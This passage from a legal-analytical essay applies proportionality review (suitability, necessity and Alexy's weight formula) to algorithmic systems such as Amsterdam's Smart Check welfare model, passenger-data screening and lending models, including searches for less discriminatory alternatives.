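The result leaves open whether another version could have worked. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations and might have increased the share that found something. The pilot's manager wanted about another year to refine the model.

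The two accounts also disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the baseline came from an earlier period, and some of the difference could reflect a change in who was applying. I still put more weight on the pilot than on the internal tests, because the pilot used live applications.

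### Passenger data and the weak reading

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a much less accurate system in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking details to a unit in each member state, which searches them automatically for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Some searches use pre-determined criteria meant to pick out people the authorities do not yet know about. Staff then review the matches.

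The judges called the number of false positives in 2018 and 2019 "fairly substantial", and the figure usually quoted from the ruling is at least five out of six people identified. They acknowledged that these errors and the people the system missed limited its suitability. But they held that it still contributed to fighting terrorism and serious crime, because a European Commission document showed that it had already identified passengers who presented a risk.

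A system can be useful even if most of its matches are wrong. Suppose that 100 out of a million passengers are worth examining, and that a system flags 300 people, 50 of them correctly. Five out of six matches are wrong, and the system misses half of the people it should find. Yet one in six flagged passengers is worth examining, compared with one in 10,000 passengers chosen at random. If the rate of success is what matters, this system does far more for its aim than Smart Check did, because it improves much more on random selection, even though Smart Check's flags were probably right more often.

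The court made no such comparison. It required only that the system had found some passengers who presented a risk, which enough random checks would also have done. This is the weak reading, and it may well have given the right answer here, but the same reasoning would have approved Smart Check.

The judges added that, because the automated searches made so many mistakes, the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. They were therefore assessing the software together with the staff who check its matches. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that member states must give those staff clear and precise criteria for deciding whether a match is valid. For other optimising systems, this suggests that an operator who relies on human review to correct errors should have to show that the review does so. Having a reviewer is not enough, since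 Amsterdam also had an employee check whether each flagged application deserved investigation, and the pilot still failed.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems for these searches, meaning systems that can change their assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such systems don't meet the directive's requirement that the criteria be pre-determined. The judges were also concerned about human review and opacity. If nobody can tell why a system produced a match, staff have little to check it against, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it effectively in court.

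The exclusion rested on the directive's wording and people's right to a remedy, so a self-learning system could be more accurate than fixed criteria and still be excluded. Verfassungsblog calls the scope of the ban debatable. On its face, the quoted wording does not cover a model that developers train once, test and then freeze, since a person can review it before use. But freezing a model does not make it understandable, so the concern about opacity could still apply.

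### Testing suitability before deployment

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* supports a more demanding approach than the CJEU's, in which doubt about an inference counts against suitability. The operator can claim a benefit only as far as the evidence supports it.

The paper applies this to an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model made accurate predictions for past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims: that the model can predict who will leave, that leaving early shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment. The test on past employees supports only the first claim, and only for the kind of people the firm used to hire. The employer would have to drop the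 claim about diligence and delay automatic rejection until it had evidence about the policy's effect on recruitment.

Some uncertainty is acceptable. Where the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. Suppose a benefits application has a high risk score, which could reflect either fraud or a confusing form. A phone call to check the details makes sense in both cases, but stopping the payments makes sense only if there is fraud, so the score alone cannot justify stopping them.

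This standard is hard to meet before deployment because the best evidence comes from using the system. A lender may have to wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay. Early results can also mislead. The health technology company Epic claimed that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time a 2021 study put the score at 0.63.

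However, reviewers can often find reasons to reject or delay a system before it runs. In Amsterdam, more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged 7%. Anyone could have compared those figures. A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own past patients before relying on it. Checks like these are much better at showing that a system is unsuitable than at showing that it will work.

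The operator will often need a trial to get positive evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes letting regulators authorise a controlled evaluation, with safeguards, without approving the disputed decisions. Amsterdam's first test was close to this, since it had no consequences for applicants. The live pilot affected applicants, so it needed its own justification.

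I think a proportionality review should treat such a trial as a separate measure, aimed at finding out whether the system works. The trial is suitable if its design can answer that question. For Smart Check, the city could have assigned applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, and had investigators assess the flagged ones without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. It would also have needed to check some unflagged applications from both groups, to see what the model and the caseworkers each missed. Some of those applicants would have been people nobody suspected, so the city would have had to keep the sample small and the checks light.

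Even a good trial shows only the combined effect of the model and the staff and procedures around it on the outcome the researchers chose to measure. If Smart Check had succeeded in Amsterdam, Rotterdam would still have needed a reason to expect the same result with its own applicants and caseworkers.

The demanding reading can therefore work in two steps. Before a trial, the operator would need to show a plausible connection to the aim, no obvious mismatch between the data and the setting, and a design that could reveal failure. Before general use, the operator would need results showing an improvement over existing practice. If the system cannot be tested safely in this way, the operator would have to rely on weaker evidence, and a court should then give the claimed benefit less weight.

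## Is there a less harmful way that works as well?

A measure fails the necessity stage if another option would achieve the aim at least as well with less harm to rights. A judge reviewing a police order can usually think of two or three alternatives, such as lighting the Prussian landowner's post. An optimising system may have thousands, because a developer can often train another model cheaply and compare it with the first. Lenders and researchers in the United States have developed ways to search for such alternatives, and have found that the results depend heavily on how they define "as well".

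### Removing dominated options

Legal theorists have modelled lawmaking as goal-directed reasoning. A legislator with an aim draws up options, predicts how each would affect the aim and the other values the law protects, and picks one. Each stage of proportionality review checks this reasoning for different mistakes. At the necessity stage, the reviewer only has to judge which of two options does better on each value, so the values don't need a common scale.

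Let g(x) be how well option x serves the aim, and h(x) the harm it does to rights. Option B defeats option A if g(B) ≥ g(A) and h(B) < h(A). Option A is necessary if no available option defeats it.

Suppose a benefits agency's model reads twelve months of each applicant's bank statements, and another model finds just as many errors by reading three. The necessity test rules out the twelve-month model without anyone having to decide how much privacy is worth. If a third model reads only one month but finds slightly fewer errors, the test can't choose between it and the three-month model. The test only rules out an option when a less harmful one works at least as well, so choosing among the remaining options requires balancing.

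Real decisions involve more than two values, and under the strict definition B must also be no worse than A on every other value that counts. If the three-month model makes more mistakes about self-employed people, it no longer defeats the twelve-month model. Each added value makes defeat rarer, so an operator can protect a system by naming more things it does well. A reviewer therefore has to decide which values count, and in particular whether saving the operator money is one of them.

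Nobody can examine every option. A reasonable decision-maker looks for alternatives with proper care, picks one that is better than doing nothing and no worse than any other option they found, and switches if a better one appears in time. So in practice, the necessity test requires the operator to search for alternatives and a reviewer to judge whether the search was good enough.

### Why the strict reading seldom changes the result

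Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender that uses model A, and a developer offers the lender model B. A refusal is wrongful if the applicant would have repaid.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 6,000 | 6,522 |
| Loans that default | 180 | 202 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 500 |

Model B halves the wrongful refusals but adds 0.1 percentage points to the default rate. If the lender's aim is to keep defaults low, B serves it slightly less well, so B is not "equally effective" and A passes. A would pass even if B eliminated wrongful refusals altogether. Most milder measures achieve slightly less of the aim, so on this reading most measures are necessary.

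Optimisation makes it harder to find a less harmful option that works as well if the reviewer measures the aim by the system's own score, because the optimiser has already picked the highest-scoring option it could find. A successful challenge would then need a less harmful option with the same score, an option the search missed, or a better measure of the aim.

Changing how the aim is measured can reverse the result. Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $300 and each default costs it $5,000. Model B's 500 extra good loans bring in $150,000 and its 22 extra defaults cost $110,000, so B earns $40,000 more than A. If the aim is profit, B beats A even on the strict reading. A lender that wants to keep A therefore has a reason to describe its aim as a low default rate.

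Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, keeps the strict reading and leaves milder alternatives that work almost as well to the balancing stage. There the judge asks whether the measure's extra gain over the alternative justifies its extra harm. For the lender, the question would be whether cutting defaults by 0.1 percentage points justifies 500 wrongful refusals. This approach keeps value judgements out of the necessity stage, but that stage then decides few cases. It also relies on judges being willing to strike measures down at the balancing stage, and Canadian judges almost never do so when a measure has passed the other stages.

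The South African legal scholar David Bilchitz would change the necessity stage itself. The judge would list the alternatives that achieve the aim in a real and substantial way, compare how well each works and how much it harms rights, and ask which is preferable overall. The judge would probably choose Model B. But judges would then start weighing at the necessity stage, so it would overlap with the balancing stage. "Real and substantial" also has no obvious cut-off.

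The European Court of Human Rights has reached similar results without announcing a new test. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), it ruled against a system that let police indefinitely keep the DNA of people who had been suspected but never convicted. Destroying the samples would presumably have meant missing some future matches, so keeping them was necessary on the strict reading. The court may have done some light weighing, in a case where the gain was small and the harm plainly large. Or it may have required a minimum gain before the state could interfere at all. A minimum is easier to apply, but somebody has to set it, and a measure that just meets it passes however much harm it does.

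Another fix is to treat two options as equally effective if they differ by less than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, model B counts as equally effective and less harmful, so model A fails the test. The reviewer then has to justify the tolerance and compare every alternative with the same baseline. If the baseline could move, somebody could propose a model slightly worse than B, then one slightly worse than that, until the lender had lost much of what it wanted. Some American lenders already use such tolerances.

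### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

Under US law, a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a protected group has a disparate impact. Someone challenging a lender's model might first show that it approves a smaller share of women than men. The lender can reply that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The challenger can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same need. This last step resembles the necessity stage of proportionality review. The doctrine has no separate balancing stage, so arguments about trade-offs tend to become arguments about whether the alternative is effective enough.

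Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that less harmful alternatives often need not reduce accuracy, contrary to a long-held assumption, because a model that makes mistakes could have made the same number of mistakes about different people.

Suppose five women and five men apply for a loan, and three of each would repay it. One model refuses two of the women who would repay and gets everyone else right, so it approves one woman and three men. Another model refuses one woman and one man who would repay and gets everyone else right, so it approves two women and two men. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, and might never find out that they differ.

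Black and colleagues count two models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than some small amount that suits the context. They argue that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. They are more cautious about how much less discriminatory it will be, because an accurate model makes few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and searching costs money.

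The second model in the example refuses as many creditworthy people as the first, but spreads the mistakes more evenly between men and women. This is an improvement under disparate impact law, which compares the shares of each group that a practice selects. A proportionality review might also count the total number of people wrongly refused. A model could close the gap between the groups by refusing more men, but this would increase that total.

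### Limits on the search

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what defence a lender could offer if it had failed to find a better model.

It could say that no better model was possible. They score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how much the lender minds approving a bad borrower. A perfect model scores 1, but if one group repays more often than another, a perfect model also approves the groups at different rates. The best score a model can reach with no gap in approval rates is

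U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who repay, with b₁ the larger. If the lender's model scores U* or less, some rule with no gap scores at least as high. If the model scores above U*, removing the whole gap must lower its score.

For example, suppose each group has 500 people, 80% of one and 60% of the other repay, and λ is 1. There are 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones. If a model starts out perfect, refusing 100 good borrowers from the first group closes the gap with the smallest loss in score. The model then approves 600 of the 700 good borrowers and scores about 0.86. A model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones scores 0.70, well below that limit. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off becomes unavoidable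 only at levels of accuracy that are often unrealistic.

This refutes the claim that accuracy always requires a gap, but it doesn't give the lender a usable model, because the calculation allows any rule, including one that requires knowing in advance who will repay.

The lender could instead say that the search was too hard. Even with full information about the population, deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, so computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves every case. But Laufer and colleagues also show that, with the same information, a lender can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. If the law ignores improvements below some small margin, the lender can therefore search thoroughly enough to meet its duty.

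Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun study a narrower version of the problem, limited to linear models, which add up weighted inputs. They use integer programming to search for the least discriminatory model on a given dataset, subject to limits on how many good borrowers it refuses and how many bad ones it approves. Their method can find a better model or certify that none exists. Such a certificate is close to what a court would want at the necessity stage, but it covers only linear models and the data the lender already has.

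Performance on existing data can also mislead a court. If no two applicants are identical, a challenger can write a rule that memorises the right answer for everyone in the lender's old data and approves everyone who has applied since. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore require that the alternative can reasonably be expected to match the original's accuracy and have a significantly smaller gap on people neither side has seen. They say no formula can settle this, so a court has to judge what is reasonable, partly by asking whether the alternative is much more complex than the original.

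A less harmful alternative may also become apparent only in hindsight. Two models may look identical during development, and the one the lender picks may turn out to discriminate more. The lender then has good reason to switch models, but the discovery does little to justify blaming it for its first choice.

### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues also tried some simple searches on two datasets. They retrained the same kind of model on random resamples of the data, or with different random starting values. They picked the model with the smallest gap on a separate evaluation set, then tested that model on a third set. One dataset, Adult, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other covers German credit applicants.

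On Adult, every search found a model with a smaller gap between groups than the average candidate. With decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in the model's score. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, it fell by up to one point and the score rose slightly. With logistic regression, a standard statistical model, it fell by 1.7 points but the score fell too. Under the strict reading, the random forest would count as a less harmful alternative, but the logistic regression would not. On the German data, which had a small initial gap and far fewer people, no search made a significant difference.

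These are modest gains from a crude method. The model that looked least discriminatory during the search was often not the least discriminatory on new data. With random forests on the Adult dataset, the search picked the least discriminatory model only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that would have discriminated less than the one it chose, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

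The lending company Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine the model it was using, which approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. Black and colleagues recount that the monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. It accepted alternatives whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's, and found several with smaller gaps in approval rates. Upstart replied that the alternative would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The work took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

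Upstart and the monitor disagreed about what "as well" means, and searching for more alternatives would not have settled it. The monitor had a good argument, since Upstart could not tell whether a model within the margin was worse. However, a small loss in performance that is hard to detect may still cost money across many loans.

### When the lender may stop

Black and colleagues want the law to require firms to make a reasonable search for less harmful alternatives before they use a model, because a firm, unlike an applicant who has been refused a loan, has the data and already tries many versions while developing the model. What counts as reasonable would depend on the firm's resources, the available tools, what its competitors do, and how large the disparity is. Black and colleagues would expect a firm to make any change that pays for itself, and to accept some net cost for further changes.

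Critics reply that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The firm keeps training models as long as it can expect a large enough further reduction in disparity, and it can use statistics to show when it has searched enough. Someone still has to decide how large a reduction justifies training another model.

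The law has never settled how effective an alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect" among the phrases that courts and regulators have used. Congress could have clarified this for employment in 1991, but it told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court ruling it disliked. The law on alternatives was unclear on that date too. The federal housing department rejected "equally effective" for its own rules because many housing practices are hard to quantify.

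*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what lenders do in practice. It reports that most firms remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within one or two per cent of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* describes other thresholds, such as accepting a less accurate model if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's own system.

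Many firms are much stricter. One interviewee described modellers who would treat a difference of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another said that some firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, but will not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. This suggests that a court should require an operator that already tolerates a loss for its own convenience to explain why the same loss is too much when people's rights are at stake.

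Lenders also make searching harder than it needs to be. US law forbids them to decide applications on the basis of race, and many take this to mean that the people who build a model should not see data on race, so a separate team tests the model. In some firms, the modellers learn only that they must change it, without seeing the test results they would need to decide how. One bank lets modellers use an automatic bias test but limits the number of runs, in case they work out people's race from the results.

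### The law in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of lending law. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

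The rule changes the regulation but not the statute, whose meaning is disputed. The CFPB says the statute's text does not provide for disparate impact claims. In a May 2026 lawsuit, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs argue that the statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics covers effects as well as intentions (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). According to the interview study, courts have consistently read the statute as the plaintiffs do. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed another suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

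Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, still have strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact, saying it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The 2024 article on the duty to search had already addressed a version of this objection, arguing that a developer who compares the overall effects of several models is not using race to decide anyone's application.

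Fewer lenders may now search for less harmful alternatives, even if the lawsuits succeed. The people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that regular visits from federal examiners motivated this search far more than the risk of private lawsuits did. One said their firm would not do the review at all without the legal risk.

### Which alternatives belong in the comparison?

Research on less discriminatory models mostly compares one model with another that predicts the same thing from the same data. Laufer and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to this comparison, but note that a challenger in court could also attack the data or the target, or propose something other than a model. A proportionality review should also consider other data, other targets and methods that don't use a model, because an operator could otherwise pass by showing that it chose the least harmful version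 of a harmful method.

Changing the objective can reduce harm more than retraining with the same one. The American hospital software selected far more Black patients for extra care when it predicted illness instead of cost. In a tax audit example from Black and colleagues, models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud, and the change needed no new data.

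A simpler rule may also be a less harmful alternative. The two-input model that predicted re-arrest almost as well as COMPAS uses much less personal information, and a defendant could check it by hand. COMPAS would pass a strict version of this test, because the simpler model does not work quite as well. It would fail if the test allowed a small loss of accuracy, and there is a strong case for allowing one here, since a difference that small could easily disappear in a new court district.

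A lottery singles nobody out and favours no group except by chance. It will rarely work as well as a model that predicts well, but it can when choosing between people the model can't reliably tell apart. Suppose a university has 100 tutoring places left and 200 students with risk scores between 0.70 and 0.72. If the scores are not precise enough to distinguish these students, ranking them helps no more than drawing lots. Ranking could also do more harm, because any bias in the model would put the same kinds of students at the bottom every year.

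Human judgement needs the same scrutiny as the model, since caseworkers make mistakes and may treat groups differently. In Amsterdam's pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, with a similar success rate. Because the city wanted fewer investigations, the caseworkers were the better option even on the strict reading. The model might have passed the test if the aim had been to find as many incorrect applications as possible.

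An operator can avoid optimisation either by giving up the aim or by pursuing it in another way. Giving up the aim does not work as well as a measure that has passed the suitability stage, because such a measure achieves more than doing nothing. Whether the aim is worth the harm is a question for the balancing stage. But another way of pursuing the aim might work as well or better. If many incorrect benefits applications come from a confusing form, the office could rewrite the form and might prevent more errors than its model would catch, without investigating anyone. A developer who searches only among models would never find that option, so the search has to start before anyone decides to build a model. The operator should also consider keeping the system but optimising less hard, which needs its own methods.

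## Weighing gains against harms to rights

The necessity stage leaves some choices to balancing, such as whether a benefits agency should use a model that finds more errors or one that reads fewer bank statements. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy defends the most developed theory of how to make such choices.

### Rights as optimisation requirements

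Alexy divides legal norms into rules and principles. People either follow a rule or break it. Germany's constitution abolishes the death penalty, for example, and a judge who applies that rule has nothing to weigh. A state can satisfy a principle, such as freedom of expression, to varying degrees. Alexy calls principles "optimization requirements" because the state must realise each one as far as the facts and the law allow. The legal limits come mostly from other principles. A newspaper's freedom to publish, for instance, may damage somebody's reputation.

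Alexy derives suitability, necessity and balancing from this definition. The first two tests rule out harm that the state could avoid without setting back its aims. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that made falconers pass a shooting exam, because the exam did nothing to make them better falconers. It also struck down a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. In both cases, one side could gain without the other losing. Economists call a situation Pareto-optimal when no such improvement is left. After that point, any gain for one side means a loss for the other, so the court has to balance them.

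On this theory, a court that uses proportionality to limit an optimising system is itself optimising. But the system searches many options for the highest score, while the court takes one measure and asks whether the gain is important enough to justify the harm. Several measures can pass, and the court need not find the best of them.

The circularity would matter more if a developer treated the theory as a specification and trained a system to maximise a combined score for everyone's rights. The developer would need a proxy for each right, and those proxies could fail in the same way that cost failed as a proxy for illness in the American hospital software.

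### Do rights demand as much as possible?

Zanghellini (2019), in *Why rights are not optimisation requirements*, argues that a right demands only what the interest behind it requires. Suppose someone is drowning in a strong current and a passer-by has a rope at their feet. The right to life obliges the passer-by to throw the rope. If the swimmer is too weak to catch it, the passer-by could jump in, and we might admire them for it. But the right to life does not require them to jump in, even though that would do more to protect the swimmer's life.

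In another of Zanghellini's examples, a patient is brain-dead with no chance of recovery, and nobody can know what the patient would have wanted. The hospital has enough staff and equipment to keep the body alive for years. If the right to life required as much life as possible, the doctors would have a duty to keep the body alive, although it would not benefit the patient. Zanghellini also worries about constitutions that protect a right too strongly. If a constitution guarantees the right to bear arms without qualification, a judge who must realise that right as far as the law allows will tend to reject gun controls that would save lives.

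Alexy had already answered a similar objection from the legal theorist Kai Möller, who reads "the greatest extent possible" as the correct extent, which judges find by moral argument. Alexy replies that the correct extent depends on balancing, because a serious interference for a slight gain cannot be correct. Judges use moral argument when they decide how serious the interference is. Ralf Poscher suggests that the state could instead guarantee a minimum level of each right. Alexy answers that the state could then seriously infringe a right for a trivial reason, as long as it left the minimum intact.

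These replies make a good case for balancing when a right conflicts with something else, but they do not answer Zanghellini's objection. They do not show that a right requires maximum fulfilment when there is little to weigh against it, as in the case of the brain-dead patient. Zanghellini accepts proportionality, including Alexy's method of weighing, as a way to resolve conflicts, and rejects only the claim that rights require maximum fulfilment. The Spanish article *Optimización de principios frente a limitación del gobierno* (2018) similarly distinguishes a reading of proportionality that optimises principles from one that limits the state.

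The disagreement affects how a designer should build privacy into an AI system. If privacy is something to maximise, it belongs in the objective function, and the designer should keep reducing the data the system reads whenever this can be done without making the system worse at its task. If it is instead a requirement to meet, the designer should work out what people's interests require and make that a constraint. The constraint has to be set at the right level, because an optimiser will often go right up to it.

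### The weight formula

Alexy's law of balancing holds that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses this as a formula. For a measure that limits a right in order to serve a competing principle, the weight of the right in that case is

C = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂).

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the competing principle:

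- I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right. I₂ is the importance of the gain, which Alexy measures by how much the competing principle would suffer if the state did not act.
- W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning how much each principle matters apart from the case. The right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Many constitutional principles have equal weights, which cancel out.
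- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence about the harm and about the gain.

Alexy rates interference and importance as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and rates abstract weights on the same scale. Evidence scores 1 if reliable, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if not evidently false. If C is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate; if C is below 1, the measure prevails; and if C is exactly 1, there is a stalemate.

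Alexy illustrates this with a case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" appeared among joke descriptions of other people, so the court thought it harmed the officer moderately at most. That gives 4/2 = 2, and the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. The court considered "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious, which gives 4/4 = 1, and it found no fault with the lower court's decision on that insult.

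The ratings double at each step because Alexy thinks rights become harder to override as interference gets worse. A finer version of the scale has nine steps, from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street is the gravest interference for the slightest reason, so the right to liberty gets a weight of 256. If the steps were numbered 1 to 9 and one rating were subtracted from the other, the weight would be only 8. In *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, Alexy (2012) offers the doubling as an answer to critics who say balancing weakens rights. Alexy would not make the scale much finer, because judges have to justify each rating and nobody could explain what "a serious light infringement of moderate kind" means.

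The formula can also represent a hard constraint by giving a right infinite abstract weight, so that no finite gain can outweigh it. UNESCO's ban on social scoring works this way.

### How much depends on one rating

Suppose a benefits agency considers three ways of using a model to find incorrect claims. The abstract weights are equal, and the agency is certain about the interference in each case.

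| Use of the model | Interference | Gain | Evidence for the gain | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments automatically | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | Plausible (1/2) | 4 / (2 × 1/2) = 4 | The right prevails |
| Read applicants' bank statements | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | Reliable (1) | 2 / 2 = 1 | Stalemate |
| Check forms for sums that do not add up | Light (1) | Moderate (2) | Reliable (1) | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | The measure prevails |

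Changing any rating by one step doubles or halves C. If a reviewer decides that reading bank statements is a serious interference, C rises to 2 and the agency must stop. If the reviewer calls it light, C falls to 0.5 and the agency may go ahead. C also rises to 2 if the evidence for the gain is only plausible. Two reviewers who disagree about only one rating could therefore reach opposite results.

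The result for stopping payments is more robust. Reliable evidence would lower C only to 2, and the agency would also have to show that the gain was serious to reach a stalemate. On the three-step scale, a serious interference can never do better than a stalemate when the abstract weights are equal and the interference is certain.

In a stalemate, Alexy gives the state discretion to act or not. This makes sense for an elected legislature, which has the authority to choose between two defensible policies. A company that runs an AI system has no such authority, and a public agency may have little. If the operator bears the burden of justification, as under the Canadian rule, a stalemate should probably count against it.

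The choice of numbers can also affect the result. When only interference and importance count, any increasing scale gives the same winner, but it may not when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a moderate interference (2) brings a serious gain (4), and the evidence for the gain is plausible (1/2). On Alexy's scale, C is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, so the measure is permissible. If serious counted as 3 instead of 4, C would be about 1.33 and the measure would fail. A reviewer would have trouble proving that a serious interference is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one.

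Alexy says that the numbers illustrate judgements and do not replace them. Judges have to argue for each rating, and in one 2006 decision the Federal Constitutional Court devoted ten pages to how serious an interference was. Critics object that values such as privacy and public safety are incommensurable, and Alexy replies that judges compare their importance under the constitution. Riehm nevertheless finds Alexy's way of building the scale opaque. *Una vez más* reports wide agreement on Alexy's laws of balancing but considers the formula a poor expression of them. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, the theory only partly matches the German court's reasoning and does not fit its decisions to strike down statutes.

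The formula is therefore most useful for finding where people disagree. If the agency and the claimants both fill it in, they can see whether they disagree about the harm, the gain or the evidence. A trial might settle a dispute about the evidence, but not one about how serious it is for the state to read someone's bank statements.

### Serious interference needs better evidence

Alexy's epistemic law of balancing requires more certain premises for more serious interferences with rights. In its decision on Germany's cannabis ban, the Federal Constitutional Court found the legislature's assumptions about the ban's benefits uncertain but "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. Even if the gain to public health was serious (scored as 4), the denominator of his formula is only 4 × 1/2 = 2. The restriction of liberty was certain, so its score is not discounted, and the ban could be constitutional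 only if that restriction was moderate (2) at most. Because the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that it did not consider the interference serious.

The same calculation gives the most serious interference that each kind of evidence can support. The table assumes that the abstract weights are equal, that the interference is certain, and that the measure passes in a stalemate, when the gains and harms weigh the same.

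| Evidence for the gain | Light gain | Moderate gain | Serious gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (1) | Light | Moderate | Serious |
| Plausible (1/2) | None | Light | Moderate |
| Not evidently false (1/4) | None | None | Light |

An operator who does not understand how a system behaves will seldom have reliable evidence that it will bring the promised gain. Before Amsterdam's live pilot, for example, a reviewer might have rated the internal test results for the city's welfare model as plausible evidence. The city could then have justified at most a moderate interference with rights, even if its aim was of the highest importance. An operator in this position could start with light interferences, such as a phone call to check a detail, and ask for permission to do more once it has better results.

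However, the formula also reduces the weight of a right when the evidence of harm is weak. This did not matter for the cannabis ban, since a criminal prohibition restricts liberty as soon as it applies. Some interferences by AI systems, such as scanning a face or reading a bank statement, are equally certain. Others, such as wrongly stopping payments or treating one group worse than another, depend on how the system behaves. If nobody has tested for these harms, R₁ may be only 1/4, so a serious harm counts for no more than a light harm that is certain.

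This causes two problems. If an operator knows equally little about the gain and the harm, R₁ and R₂ cancel out, and the formula gives the same result as for a well-understood system. An operator can also lower C by testing only for the gain. With a serious harm rated 1/4 and a moderate gain rated 1, C is (4 × 1/4) / 2 = 0.5 and the system passes. If the operator had tested for the harm and confirmed it, C would be 2 and the system would fail.

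Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe a similar problem, which they call "risk hacking". The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets stricter rules for riskier systems. It leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that build or use a system, and those companies benefit from a low rating. A company that counts only the harms it has observed can collect little data, observe no harm and report a zero probability of harm.

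A company can also make a risk look smaller by choosing how to express it. Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a year and wrongly stops someone's payments in one of every 10,000. The risk per decision is 0.01%, but the system will harm about five people a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. They add that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of the resulting range.

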